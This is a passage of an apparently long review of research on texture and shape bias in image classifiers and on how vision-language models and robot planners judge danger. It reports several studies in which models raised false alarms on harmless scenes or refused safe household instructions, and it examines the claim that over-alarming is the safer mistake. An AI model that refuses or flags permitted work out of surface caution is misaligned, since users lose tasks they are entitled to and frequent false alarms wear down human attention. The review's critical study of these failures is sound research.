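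It is less certain how far these results apply to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the demonstrations use partly synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature. Few real cues are as clear-cut as a digit pasted above a truck. Texture is the cue that researchers have studied most in real photographs.

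### Shape against texture

Many researchers used to think that image classifiers recognize objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. This was the common view of *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image and combine the results layer by layer. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ("CNN" stands for convolutional neural network.)

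An algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another produced 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant or bottle. The networks classified the same images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 17 to 43 percent for three other networks.

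Texture works well as a shortcut on ImageNet. A network that cannot combine information across more than 9 by 9 pixels, an area far too small for the outline of a cat, still included the correct category in its top five predictions 70 percent of the time.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The 9-pixel network's accuracy was then only 10 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images classified by shape in 81 percent of images whose shape and texture conflicted, which shows that the architecture was capable of using shape. Training on stylized images alone reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 percent. Training on both kinds, followed by further training on ordinary photographs, gave 76.7 percent.

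### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of the cue-conflict experiment. The borrowed textures included colors and fragments of outline, so a network could match the texture image without relying on texture. The texture often filled the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them toward shape.

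Burgert and colleagues suppress one kind of information in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measure how much accuracy remains. They suppress texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and remove color by converting the image to gray. Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of a single part. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

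| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks such as ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape, not texture. Smoothing away the texture in images reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth, while shuffling small tiles of each image, which leaves the texture intact, reduced it by almost three quarters.

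This result and the cue-conflict result can both be correct, because a cue-conflict test measures which cue a network prefers, while a suppression test measures how much it relies on a cue. For example, a network might give each category 3 points if the texture matches and 2 points if the shape matches. For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network answers "elephant". It follows the texture in every such conflict, so its share of shape decisions is zero. But if one removes the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none, so the network doesn't need texture to answer correctly, even though it always prefers it.

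The suppression results also have a weakness, because the experiments did not suppress the cues equally. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, nearly the same smoothing filter left 52 percent of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape. A network that keeps 80 percent of its accuracy when about half the texture is removed may still rely on texture a good deal.

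Other ways of separating the cues give different results. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture by letting colors spread along edges but hardly across them. The accuracy of ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, fell from 98.9 to 32.6 percent. When they removed shape by filling 32 irregular cells with randomly chosen pieces of the same image, the network still scored 84.8 percent. Burgert and colleagues' grid had a similar number of pieces, 36, but it sharply reduced ResNet-50's accuracy. Differences between the two networks and their training may matter, but the contrast suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how one removes a cue.

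Heinert and colleagues' measure correlates strongly with the cue-conflict measure across 43 networks. By their measure, older convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape, while *transformers*, which can pass information directly between distant parts of an image, rely on the two nearly equally. A few recent convolutional networks rely slightly more on shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both designs. It shows that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognize at all. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they named the shape in only 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent. The share of shape decisions does not reflect this low accuracy, since a network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same share as one that gets 80 and 20 percent right.

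A proposed replacement for the cue-conflict test uses images that each show one cue clearly. They come from ten categories that people recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognize by texture, such as brain coral. On a texture-preference scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 scores 0.49 with these images and 0.77 with the cue-conflict images. The near-perfect balance may partly reflect the choice of categories. Still, these results make it hard to argue that ResNet-50 has a strong and general preference for texture.

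A network's share of shape decisions can change while the network stays the same, so a higher share doesn't always mean that the network has learned more about shape. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images before showing them to a CLIP-type network. Its share of shape decisions rose steadily from 60 percent as the blur increased, because blurring removes fine texture. Moderate blur also made the network's mistakes more like those of people.

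The evidence now supports a narrower claim than the title of the 2018 paper. When shape and texture conflict, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks of that generation usually follow the texture, and with basic training they depend heavily on small local details. Neither habit is inherent to convolution, since training on stylized images changed the preference and modern training more than doubled the accuracy networks kept when local shape was removed. The type of image also matters. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images lose much more accuracy without texture, probably because fields and housing look like patterns from above, while many medical networks depend more on color.

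*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks still prefer texture on images where texture and shape conflict, and that networks trained with language guidance shift markedly toward shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) achieves a similar shift by other means and sensibly describes it as a change of preference rather than proof that the networks rely less on texture.

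### Recognizing the arrangement of parts

When shape and texture conflict, a network can follow shape by picking up pieces of outline, without registering how the pieces fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks register the arrangement. Each pair of generated pictures uses the same 16 square tiles, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so a network cannot identify the animal from the tiles alone. A network scores only if it gets both pictures in a pair right. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

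The scores of 86 networks on the anagrams ranged from near chance to almost human. ResNet-50 scored 17 percent. Two transformers of the same size both had about 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on category labels scored 24 percent on the anagrams, while the one trained to match images with text scored 78 percent. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network is sensitive to how parts are arranged, and the type of training seems to matter a great deal.

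Stylized training greatly raises the share of shape decisions but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The anagram score also better predicted whether a network uses the object instead of the background, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.32 for the share of shape decisions. This is relevant to shortcuts such as using grass to identify cows, where the cue is in the background.

Doshi and colleagues also looked at how one high-scoring transformer solves the task. Its score dropped sharply when they let each part of the image exchange information only with its close neighbors, most of all when they did this in the middle layers. The score changed little when they allowed exchange only between distant parts. The network evidently uses relations across the whole object, which the 9-pixel network cannot do.

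A preference for shape may not bring a network closer to human vision in other respects either. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies images altered so heavily that people no longer recognize them, although a network still gives them the original label. The alterations destroy texture much faster than edges, so a network that relies more on shape should presumably cope better. Borji gave images made for one convolutional network to a small transformer and a second convolutional network. At all but the mildest alterations, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than the second convolutional network. This is weak evidence against the idea that texture bias explains the gap between networks and people, because the transformer was tiny and Borji took its shape bias from earlier papers on transformers instead of measuring it.

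### A toy knife has the shape of a knife

A classifier that exactly matched the human preference for shape would still not necessarily recognize danger. "Knife" is one of the 16 categories in the cue-conflict experiment, and such a classifier would give that label to both a kitchen knife and a foam prop with the same outline. The label is a reasonable name for both objects, but it would be wrong as a warning about the prop.

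Two objects with the same outline can differ in material, a functional property that the outline doesn't reveal. Conversely, a shard from a broken plate cuts well but looks nothing like a knife. Shape can matter for harm, as the edge of a blade does, but a classifier can use contours to name an object without learning anything about what the object would do to a hand.

The cue-conflict experiment tests how a classifier names an altered picture, and it counts the shape answer as the human one because people usually give it. A high share of shape decisions therefore shows agreement with how people name things. The experiment was not designed to test whether a classifier recognizes harm by causal role. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper on shortcuts that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The intended rule for naming animals is plausibly about shape,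 but the rule for recognizing hazards has to be about what happens when somebody touches the object, steps on it or drives over it.

Texture is sometimes better evidence of a hazard than shape. Ice leaves the shape of a road unchanged and shows up as a sheen, and worn insulation may differ from sound insulation only in its surface. Training on stylized images teaches a network to disregard such differences. A developer who replaced a texture-biased hazard detector with a shape-biased one, hoping to improve safety, could end up with a detector that misses ice.

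## How vision-language models judge danger in images

An image classifier names what is in a picture, but a user can ask a vision-language model whether the scene is dangerous. In principle this avoids the toy knife problem, because the model can take into account what an object is made of, who is near it and what they are doing. But tests from 2025 and 2026 found that models often base their answers on how a scene looks. These tests used models older than the best current ones, so the exact error rates are probably out of date.

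### Scenes that only look like emergencies

In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul rushed to fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on television screens. Choi and colleagues mention these incidents in presenting VERI, a set of 100 pairs of generated images that each match an emergency with a harmless look-alike. Models tested on it mistook ketchup for blood. In one pair, the emergency is a person who needs resuscitation, and the look-alike is a training session with a mannequin. Three people revised every pair until they all agreed that one scene clearly required help and the other clearly did not.

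In the study by Choi and colleagues, the 17 models recognized 70 to 100 percent of the emergencies but also called 31 to 96 percent of the harmless scenes dangerous. All 17 were wrong about the same seven harmless scenes, including a thunderstorm on the screen of a drive-in theater. The false-alarm rates in the paper's text are too low for the best-known models, at 38 percent for GPT-4o, 39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 for Claude Sonnet 4. The supplement lists 54, 54 and 66 errors out of 100, which agree with the paper's own precision and recall figures.

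Larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, false alarms fell from 96 to 48 as the models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but in the InternVL3 family the middle-sized model had the fewest, at 31. Four models were also tested on 25 pairs of real photographs. They identified 88 to 100 percent of the emergencies, but 32 to 43 percent of their alarms were false.

Choi and colleagues classify 88 to 98 percent of each model's false alarms as exaggeration, meaning the model identified the image's contents correctly but overstated the risk. Shown an image of a farmer harvesting carrots, one model warned that the soil might collapse and bury him. The other false alarms were misperceptions, like the ketchup. The percentages make this division look firmer than it is. The paper describes the mistake about a flood on a poster as a misperception, but the supplement counts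 none among the errors about natural disasters. The reason a model gives may also not be what produced its answer.

When instructed to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, four of the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies. Choi and colleagues also tried different alarm thresholds. Their figures imply that missed emergencies outnumber false alarms at the best threshold, although they concluded that false alarms still dominate. At that threshold, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 would raise about 18 false alarms and miss 37 emergencies per 100 images of each kind, and Phi-3.5-vision would raise 24 and miss 29.

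### Unusual or dangerous?

VERI does not show why a model raises a false alarm. One of its harmless scenes shows a magician with a playing card in his mouth, and a model might call the scene dangerous because it resembles choking or merely because it is odd. Indukuri and colleagues therefore label danger and oddity separately. Of their 610 images, 213 are ordinary and safe, 113 are unusual but harmless, 111 are dangerous but not unusual, and 173 are both dangerous and unusual.

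An image generator produced the pictures from descriptions of scenes in public datasets, such as construction sites and natural disasters. The researchers, who are not safety experts, labeled the pictures themselves and discarded those they could not agree on. This probably makes the test easier than inspecting a real site, where borderline cases remain.

Six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the small Ministral 3B, judged whether each image contained a hazard and whether it contained an anomaly. They were given three kinds of prompt, all of which defined both terms. The first added only brief instructions, the second told the model to look for hazards and then anomalies before answering, and the third gave four worked examples. The table shows the range across models for the hazard question. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of hazards found,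 and F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that is high only if both are high.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.60–0.77 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.82 |
| Step by step | 0.60–0.73 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.83 |
| Four examples | 0.75–0.82 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.85 |

Indukuri and colleagues used equal numbers of images from each class, so half were dangerous, and a model that always answered "hazard" would have had an F1 of 0.67. This makes the best F1 of 0.85 less impressive. Models came closest to always answering "hazard" when asked to search for hazards step by step.

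Gemini 3 Flash, given four examples, had the lowest error across the two questions, with 23 percent of its labels wrong. Each image has two labels, so up to 46 percent of images could have at least one mistake. The model's precision and recall imply that about 16 percent of its hazard labels and 31 percent of its anomaly labels were wrong. The researchers also found it harder to agree about anomalies than about hazards.

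Indukuri and colleagues infer that models frequently mistake the unusual for the dangerous. Comparing how often a model sees a hazard in the unusual harmless images and in the ordinary safe ones would test this directly, but the paper reports neither rate. GPT-4.1's figures imply that, with step-by-step prompting, it saw hazards in about 40 percent of all harmless images. It could have flagged 79 percent of the unusual ones and none of the ordinary ones, which would be strong evidence of confusion, or 40 percent of each, which would mean that oddity made no difference.

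The claim that separating the two ideas improves judgment calls for the same caution. On VERI, the instructions-only prompt was significantly more accurate than Choi and colleagues' original question. But that prompt also defines a hazard as something that would cause *immediate* harm and states that normal activities in a suitable place are safe. These additions, rather than the anomaly question, could explain the improvement. The prompt with four examples, which was best for hazards in the new images, did poorly on VERI.

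Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) give more direct evidence in *SAVeS* that cues can change a judgment while the danger stays the same. They found that simple markers and prompts directing attention to parts of an image could make models recognize real hazards or report hazards that weren't there.

### A worker and an excavator

A model that calls a safe scene dangerous may have failed to detect an object, or it may have detected the objects but not their arrangement. It may also have encoded both and still given the wrong answer. These failures need different remedies, but an error rate cannot distinguish them. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tried to tell them apart using a common danger on construction sites, an excavator striking a worker.

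Zhou started with photographs that contained a worker and an excavator, and used image-editing tools to make three versions of each scene: one with no worker, one with a worker close to the machine, and one with the same worker far away. Zhou discarded unconvincing edits by hand, which left 355 scenes. The median distance from the excavator was about 0.8 machine sizes for the near worker and about 2.2 for the far worker.

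Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, were asked whether the visible worker was inside the excavator's operating zone or close enough to be struck, and had to answer "hazard" or "safe". The scores in the table are roughly the log odds of "hazard" against "safe", so the answer changes from "safe" to "hazard" when the score rises above zero.

| | No worker | Worker far away | Worker near |
|---|---|---|---|
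| Qwen, answers of "hazard" | 11% | 76% | 85% |
| Qwen, average score | −0.79 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| InternVL, answers of "hazard" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL, average score | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |

Distance had some influence, since the near version scored higher in 79 percent of Qwen's pairs and 73 percent of InternVL's. But adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving that worker into danger raised it by only another 0.62. For InternVL the increases were 3.26 and 1.03. Even in the quarter of scenes where the worker was farthest away, Qwen answered "hazard" 66 percent of the time.

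A worker's presence matters for harm only in combination with position, because the excavator is unlikely to strike someone far away. Adding a distant worker should therefore barely change the score. Instead, the models' scores behave more like a sum in which presence counts for two to three times as much as position.

Zhou tested whether the models' internal activations contained the worker's position by training *probes*, simple classifiers that take those activations as input. If a probe can tell near workers from far ones in scenes it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. Performance was measured as the chance that a random near image gets a higher score than a random far one, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen's answers reached 0.68 and its probe 0.82, while InternVL's answers reached 0.63 and its probe 0.91. Other probes trained on Qwen's activations detected the presence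 of workers and excavators almost perfectly.

On these edited images, then, the model's main problem was that it failed to use information it had encoded. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms about distant workers, the probes correctly indicated both objects and the distance. Zhou also used the probe to correct the answers, shifting Qwen's internal state away from "hazard" only when the probe indicated a distant worker. At a setting where Qwen still caught 78 percent of the near workers, this method cleared 58 percent of the far scenes, compared with 36 percent from adjusting the alarm threshold alone. The same method changed none of InternVL's answers. Removing groups of components or single neurons did not selectively reduce false alarms in either model.

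*EviSafe* (2026) reports a similar gap in another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision. The model was fairly good at identifying the relevant evidence when given a structured prompt, but it often failed to act safely on that evidence in an ordinary exchange.

Zhou concludes that better object recognition is unlikely to reduce these false alarms. This goes further than the evidence, because the distance probe scored 0.52 on real photographs, which is close to guessing. Perhaps the model encodes distance in those photographs in a form this probe could not detect, or perhaps it doesn't encode distance well. The false alarms did carry over to the same photographs. Qwen flagged 93 percent of the 70 dangerous scenes, with workers inside the operating radius, and 89 percent of the 70 safe ones, with workers outside it.

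The co-occurrence explanation, that the model learned to associate workers and excavators together with accidents, also fits Qwen better than InternVL. InternVL answered "hazard" even when there was no worker, and for 52 percent of photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. This looks more like a general tendency to answer "hazard" when asked about hazards. Zhou did not examine the training data, so it remains a plausible guess for both models that the association came from there.

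Many test sets would hide this problem. If most of the safe images lack either the worker or the excavator, a model can score well by detecting the pair and ignoring the distance between them. The real photographs revealed Qwen's problem only because every safe one contained both a worker and an excavator.

### Knowing a property and judging a situation

Zhou's models had to work out the arrangement of a scene from pixels. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) also tested how models perform when given the arrangement in words. They turned 362 written laboratory scenarios into *scene graphs*, structured lists of objects, their states and their relations, such as which container is stored in which cabinet. They generated 1,207 images from these graphs. A scene counts as hazardous only if something has gone wrong,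 such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection.

Each object in a graph can also have a hazard attribute, such as "flammable" or "breakable". These attributes describe what could happen to an object, and they appear in harmless scenes too. The table compares models given only the graph's text, with and without the attributes.

| | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with | F1 without | F1 with |
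|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The attributes helped LLaVA, the weakest model, hardly affected Claude, left Gemini 3 Pro's score unchanged at 0.96, and hurt the other models. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that the attributes supplied knowledge about hazards that LLaVA lacked, while the stronger models already had that knowledge and, when given the attributes, inferred hazards that were not there.

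The precision and recall figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the attributes made all five models in the table more likely to report a hazard. LLaVA had been missing 63 percent of the hazards, so it had a lot of room to improve. Llama had been missing only 10 percent, so most of its additional reports were false alarms. Its false-alarm rate on harmless scenes rose from about 9 to 33 percent. Its average error in counting the hazards in a scene rose from 0.24 to 1.35, which suggests that it was counting flammable and breakable things as hazards in themselves.

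"Flammable" means that something would burn if it met a flame. The danger in a scene also depends on whether there is a flame nearby, whether the container is open and whether anyone is exposed. In the terms of the standards guide, the attribute identifies a hazard but not a hazardous situation. A model can correctly identify a solvent as flammable and still misjudge a closed bottle of it in a cabinet as dangerous. While checking the images, Chakraborty and colleagues saw the same mistake in GPT-5.2 Pro, which judged a laboratory hazardous because it contained a biohazard waste container, even though that is where the waste is supposed to go.

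The experiment calls the field holding the attributes "Hazard", so some models may have reacted to that word rather than to the information that an object can burn or break. Repeating the test with a neutral field name would show how much the word matters.

Another way to keep properties and situations apart is to write the situation into a rule. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) define a hazard as a violation of a safety rule and label 3,006 images of traffic, construction sites and warehouses by whether each rule is followed, broken or irrelevant. A rule can specify where a person stands in relation to a machine, which a list of dangerous objects cannot. But to avoid ambiguity, they removed clauses with words such as "except" and "unless". Such clauses often specify when a normally dangerous thing is safe.

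### Are false alarms the safer mistake?

Indukuri and colleagues write that false alarms like the one about ketchup are still better than missed hazards. For a single image this is usually right, since a needless check takes a few minutes and a missed hazard can be fatal. Choi and colleagues similarly accept that medical triage should favor recall. But real hazards are rare, so a monitoring system has far more opportunities to raise false alarms than to catch real dangers.

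Let $\pi$ be the share of images that show a real hazard, $s$ the share of hazards the system flags, and $f$ the share of harmless images it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a camera system checks 10,000 images of work near excavators, and a worker is in danger in 1 percent of them. At the rates Zhou measured for Qwen on real photographs, the system would flag 93 of the 100 dangerous scenes and about 8,770 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. The table gives this share for other cases.

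| Share of alarms that are false | Hazard in 50% of images | In 10% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on construction photographs ($s=0.93$, $f=0.89$) | 49% | 90% | 99% |
| InternVL3 8B on VERI ($s=0.80$, $f=0.31$) | 28% | 78% | 97% |
| An imagined better system ($s=0.93$, $f=0.01$) | 1% | 9% | 52% |

VERI's harmless images are deliberately confusing, so the second row understates how well the system would do on everyday scenes. But even if a system wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless images, most of its alarms will be false when hazards are this rare. Tests in which half the images are dangerous make all of these systems look much better than they would in use.

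It can be acceptable for most of a detector's alarms to be false. In the excavator example there are about 94 false alarms for each real one, and someone who considers a missed hazard more than 94 times as bad as a needless check should still look at every flagged image. But Qwen hardly helps this person decide where to look, because about 1 in 95 of the images it flags shows a real hazard, compared with 1 in 160 of those it clears. The severity of a missed hazard is a good reason to set a sensitive threshold, but it doesn't make a detector useful if it can barely tell dangerous scenes from safe ones.

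False alarms can also lead to missed hazards. Zhou, like Choi and colleagues, warns of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to a system that is usually wrong, although neither study measured it. Even mild fatigue could cancel the benefit of a higher detection rate. A system that finds 93 percent of hazards prevents less harm than a quieter one that finds 80 percent if people check every alarm from the quieter system but ignore more than 14 percent of alarms from the noisier one.

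A model that tends to overreact can still miss real dangers. Claude Sonnet 4 called 66 percent of VERI's harmless look-alikes dangerous. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed 53 percent of the hazardous scenes in Chakraborty and colleagues' laboratory images when given only the image, although 94 percent of the scenes it flagged were hazardous. The comparison is rough because the tests used different questions and images. Still, the results are what one would expect from models that respond to surface risk, because VERI's harmless scenes resemble emergencies, while a chemist without goggles looks much like one wearing them.

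## How robots and vehicles judge whether an action is dangerous

Unlike a monitoring camera, which only has to judge a scene, a robot also has to judge whether its next action would cause harm there, as in the example of the plant above the power strip. Choi and colleagues built the guard model EMBGuard around such cases, so they distinguish between hazard, action and risk. In their definition, a risk arises only when the action interacts with a hazard.

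### A jar of soup

Suppose a robot finds a jar of soup whose lid is either loose or sealed. The robot can either store the jar or heat it.

| | Lid loose | Lid sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Put the jar in a cupboard | Harmless | Harmless |
| Heat the jar | Harmless, because steam escapes | Dangerous, because pressure builds until the jar bursts |

Sealing a jar changes the outcome only if the robot then heats it. A rule that flags every sealed jar raises a false alarm about one stored in a cupboard, and a rule that flags all heating raises a false alarm about a jar heated with its lid loose.

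EMBGuard's training data contain four kinds of case, which a jar can illustrate. Heating a sealed jar is dangerous. Storing the sealed jar is safe even though the hazard is present, and heating an open jar is safe because the hazard is gone. In the fourth kind, a scene contains several hazards and the action determines which one matters. If a knife is also hidden under a dish towel, heating the sealed jar risks an explosion and picking up the towel risks a cut.

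*MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes a test of 800 instructions for household robots, whose explosion hazards include heating sealed containers. Half of the instructions are dangerous, and the other half are safe but worded much like dangerous ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl rather than a metal one in the microwave. With GPT-4, ordinary robot planners refused fewer than 10 percent of unsafe instructions. A prompt to reason about safety raised this to 85 percent, but the planner then also refused up to 40 percent of safe instructions and completed only 32 percent of safe tasks. When several copies of the model debated each instruction and another copy scored their arguments, the system refused 92 percent of unsafe instructions and completed 73 percent of safe tasks.

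### Changing the properties of objects

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) build the test cases in *CAPSafe* by editing object properties. They define 41 causes of harm, each consisting of an action, the kinds of object involved and the property values that make the action hazardous. For example, wiping a stove burner with a cloth is hazardous if the burner is on or still hot. To make an unsafe case, they set those properties to dangerous values in the description of a simulated home. For a safe case with the same action, they leave the properties unchanged or set them to harmless values.

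This produced 732,370 cases, from which the researchers chose 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases, each set as varied as possible. They chose the two sets separately, so a safe case in the final test may be missing its unsafe counterpart. The test therefore measures how often a model is right overall, but not how often it changes its answer when only the crucial property changes.

The models receive a description of the home as structured text, so they don't have to interpret images. The description can state whether a lid is loose or screwed tight, which a photograph might not show. The table shows the results for all nine models in percent. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the models had to plan whole tasks.

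| | Unsafe actions flagged | Safe actions cleared | Tasks completed safely, no safety hints | Tasks completed safely, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 77.3 | 35.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 | 84.0 | 25.1 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 78.6 | 25.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 93.4 | 15.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.4 | 69.4 | 16.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 16.5 | 44.9 |
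| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2 | 88.6 | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 59.6 | 11.9 | 19.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.4 | 73.2 | 10.7 | 15.6 |

The three models that caught the most unsafe actions also rejected 16 to 23 percent of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate overall, at 92.6 percent. Some apparent errors may be disagreements with the rules, which count closing a drawer on a wet towel as a hazard, for example. Still, most of the 41 causes are uncontroversial. Good models can evidently work out from an object's properties whether a single action is safe.

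### Why safe plans are harder

The planning test has 243 tasks, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast, in homes with about 96 objects and 12 potential hazards each. About five of the hazards can occur during the task, for instance if the robot microwaves a plate with a metal knife on it. The other seven are dangers the robot could leave behind, such as a burner that is still on. Every task has at least one safe solution. A simulator runs each plan and counts it as safe only if nothing goes wrong at any step.

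Some of the drop from single actions to plans occurs because a plan gives a model more chances to miss a hazard. Qwen3-32B caught 91.8 percent of hazards in single actions, so it would avoid 12 independent hazards with probability $0.918^{12} \approx 0.36$. Without safety hints, 28 percent of its plans were free of hazards, not far below that estimate. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2 percent, which would give $0.992^{12} \approx 0.91$, but only 37 percent of its plans were free of hazards. The calculation is rough, because a plan can avoid some hazards by using other objects, but accumulated misses can't explain most of Gemini's drop. A likelier reason is that the single-action prompt asked about safety, while the basic planning prompt asked only for a plan that completes the task.

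The effect of better prompts fits this explanation. When Gemini received examples of plans that avoid hazards, general safety guidelines and a request to review its own plan, the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 36 to 78 percent. For Qwen3-32B, no prompt raised the share above 31 percent, partly because it failed almost half the tasks anyway. Averaged over all models, plans revised in this way left 57 percent of the hazards they encountered unaddressed, corrected 32 percent, for instance by washing a dirty plate, and avoided 11 percent by choosing another object.

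A robot can also look safe because it is incompetent. Without hints, the small Qwen3-4B produced hazard-free plans exactly as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but it completed only 30 percent of the tasks, while Gemini completed 93 percent. A plan that handles irrelevant objects rarely causes harm, so the table counts only tasks that were both completed and safe.

### Guard models trained on edited scenes

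A separate guard model can check each action so that the planner only has to handle the task. Choi and colleagues built the training data for one such model, EMBGuard, from 2,400 written scenarios. They turned each hazard into a scene graph, then edited the graph or the action. For a robot watering a plant above a power strip, for example, they could remove the strip or have the robot move it instead of watering. An image generator drew the scenes, and GPT-5.1 checked that the images preserved the important relations. This produced 15,100 pairs of an image and an action, about half of them harmless, which they used to train two small vision-language models with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

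The larger version judged 71.2 percent of cases correctly on generated images held out from training, up from 58.3 percent before training. On 329 real photographs, it improved from 47.3 to 54.3 percent. But 179 of those photographs show risky cases, so a model that always answered "risky" would score 54.4 percent. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4 percent and wrongly flagged 83.3 percent of the harmless cases as risky. People scored 85.6 percent on a sample of the photographs, so most cases are clear enough for people to judge.

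Choi and colleagues say EMBGuard's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. It raises fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not fewer than every large model. In simulated household tasks, the 4-billion-parameter EMBGuard correctly judged 61.5 percent of the safe steps to be safe, compared with 42.8 percent for Gemini and 71.0 percent for GPT-5.1.

The robot also has to respond to the danger it detects. When a guard model had correctly identified both the hazard and the type of risk, planners chose a suitable remedy 90.4 percent of the time. This fell to 58.6 percent when the hazard was wrong and 28.4 percent when both were wrong. For example, a planner wrongly told that a kettle on a wet sink is a slipping hazard may wipe the floor. On the photographs, EMBGuard named the right hazard in only 14.6 percent of the risky cases it had flagged, and GPT-5.1 in 33.4 percent.

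*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) edits photographs of real rooms instead of generating whole scenes. Given a photograph, one model generates a harmless instruction, such as heating food in the microwave, and plans two edits. An image editor then puts a metal bowl in the microwave in one version and a ceramic bowl in the other. The instruction and the rest of the room stay the same, so a model can't tell the two versions apart just by detecting the microwave. The training set has 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones.

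Before judging an action, HomeGuard must also draw boxes around the object it is about to handle and anything nearby that could make the action dangerous. Part of its training rewards it for placing these boxes correctly. The table shows results in percent on 512 unsafe and 272 safe test images.

| | Unsafe scenes flagged | Correct danger described | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 67.6 | 33.2 | 32.6 |
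| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0 | 74.9 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 61.0 | 25.2 |
| HomeGuard-4B | 90.0 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| HomeGuard-4B, no reward for boxes | 91.0 | 51.0 | 42.4 |

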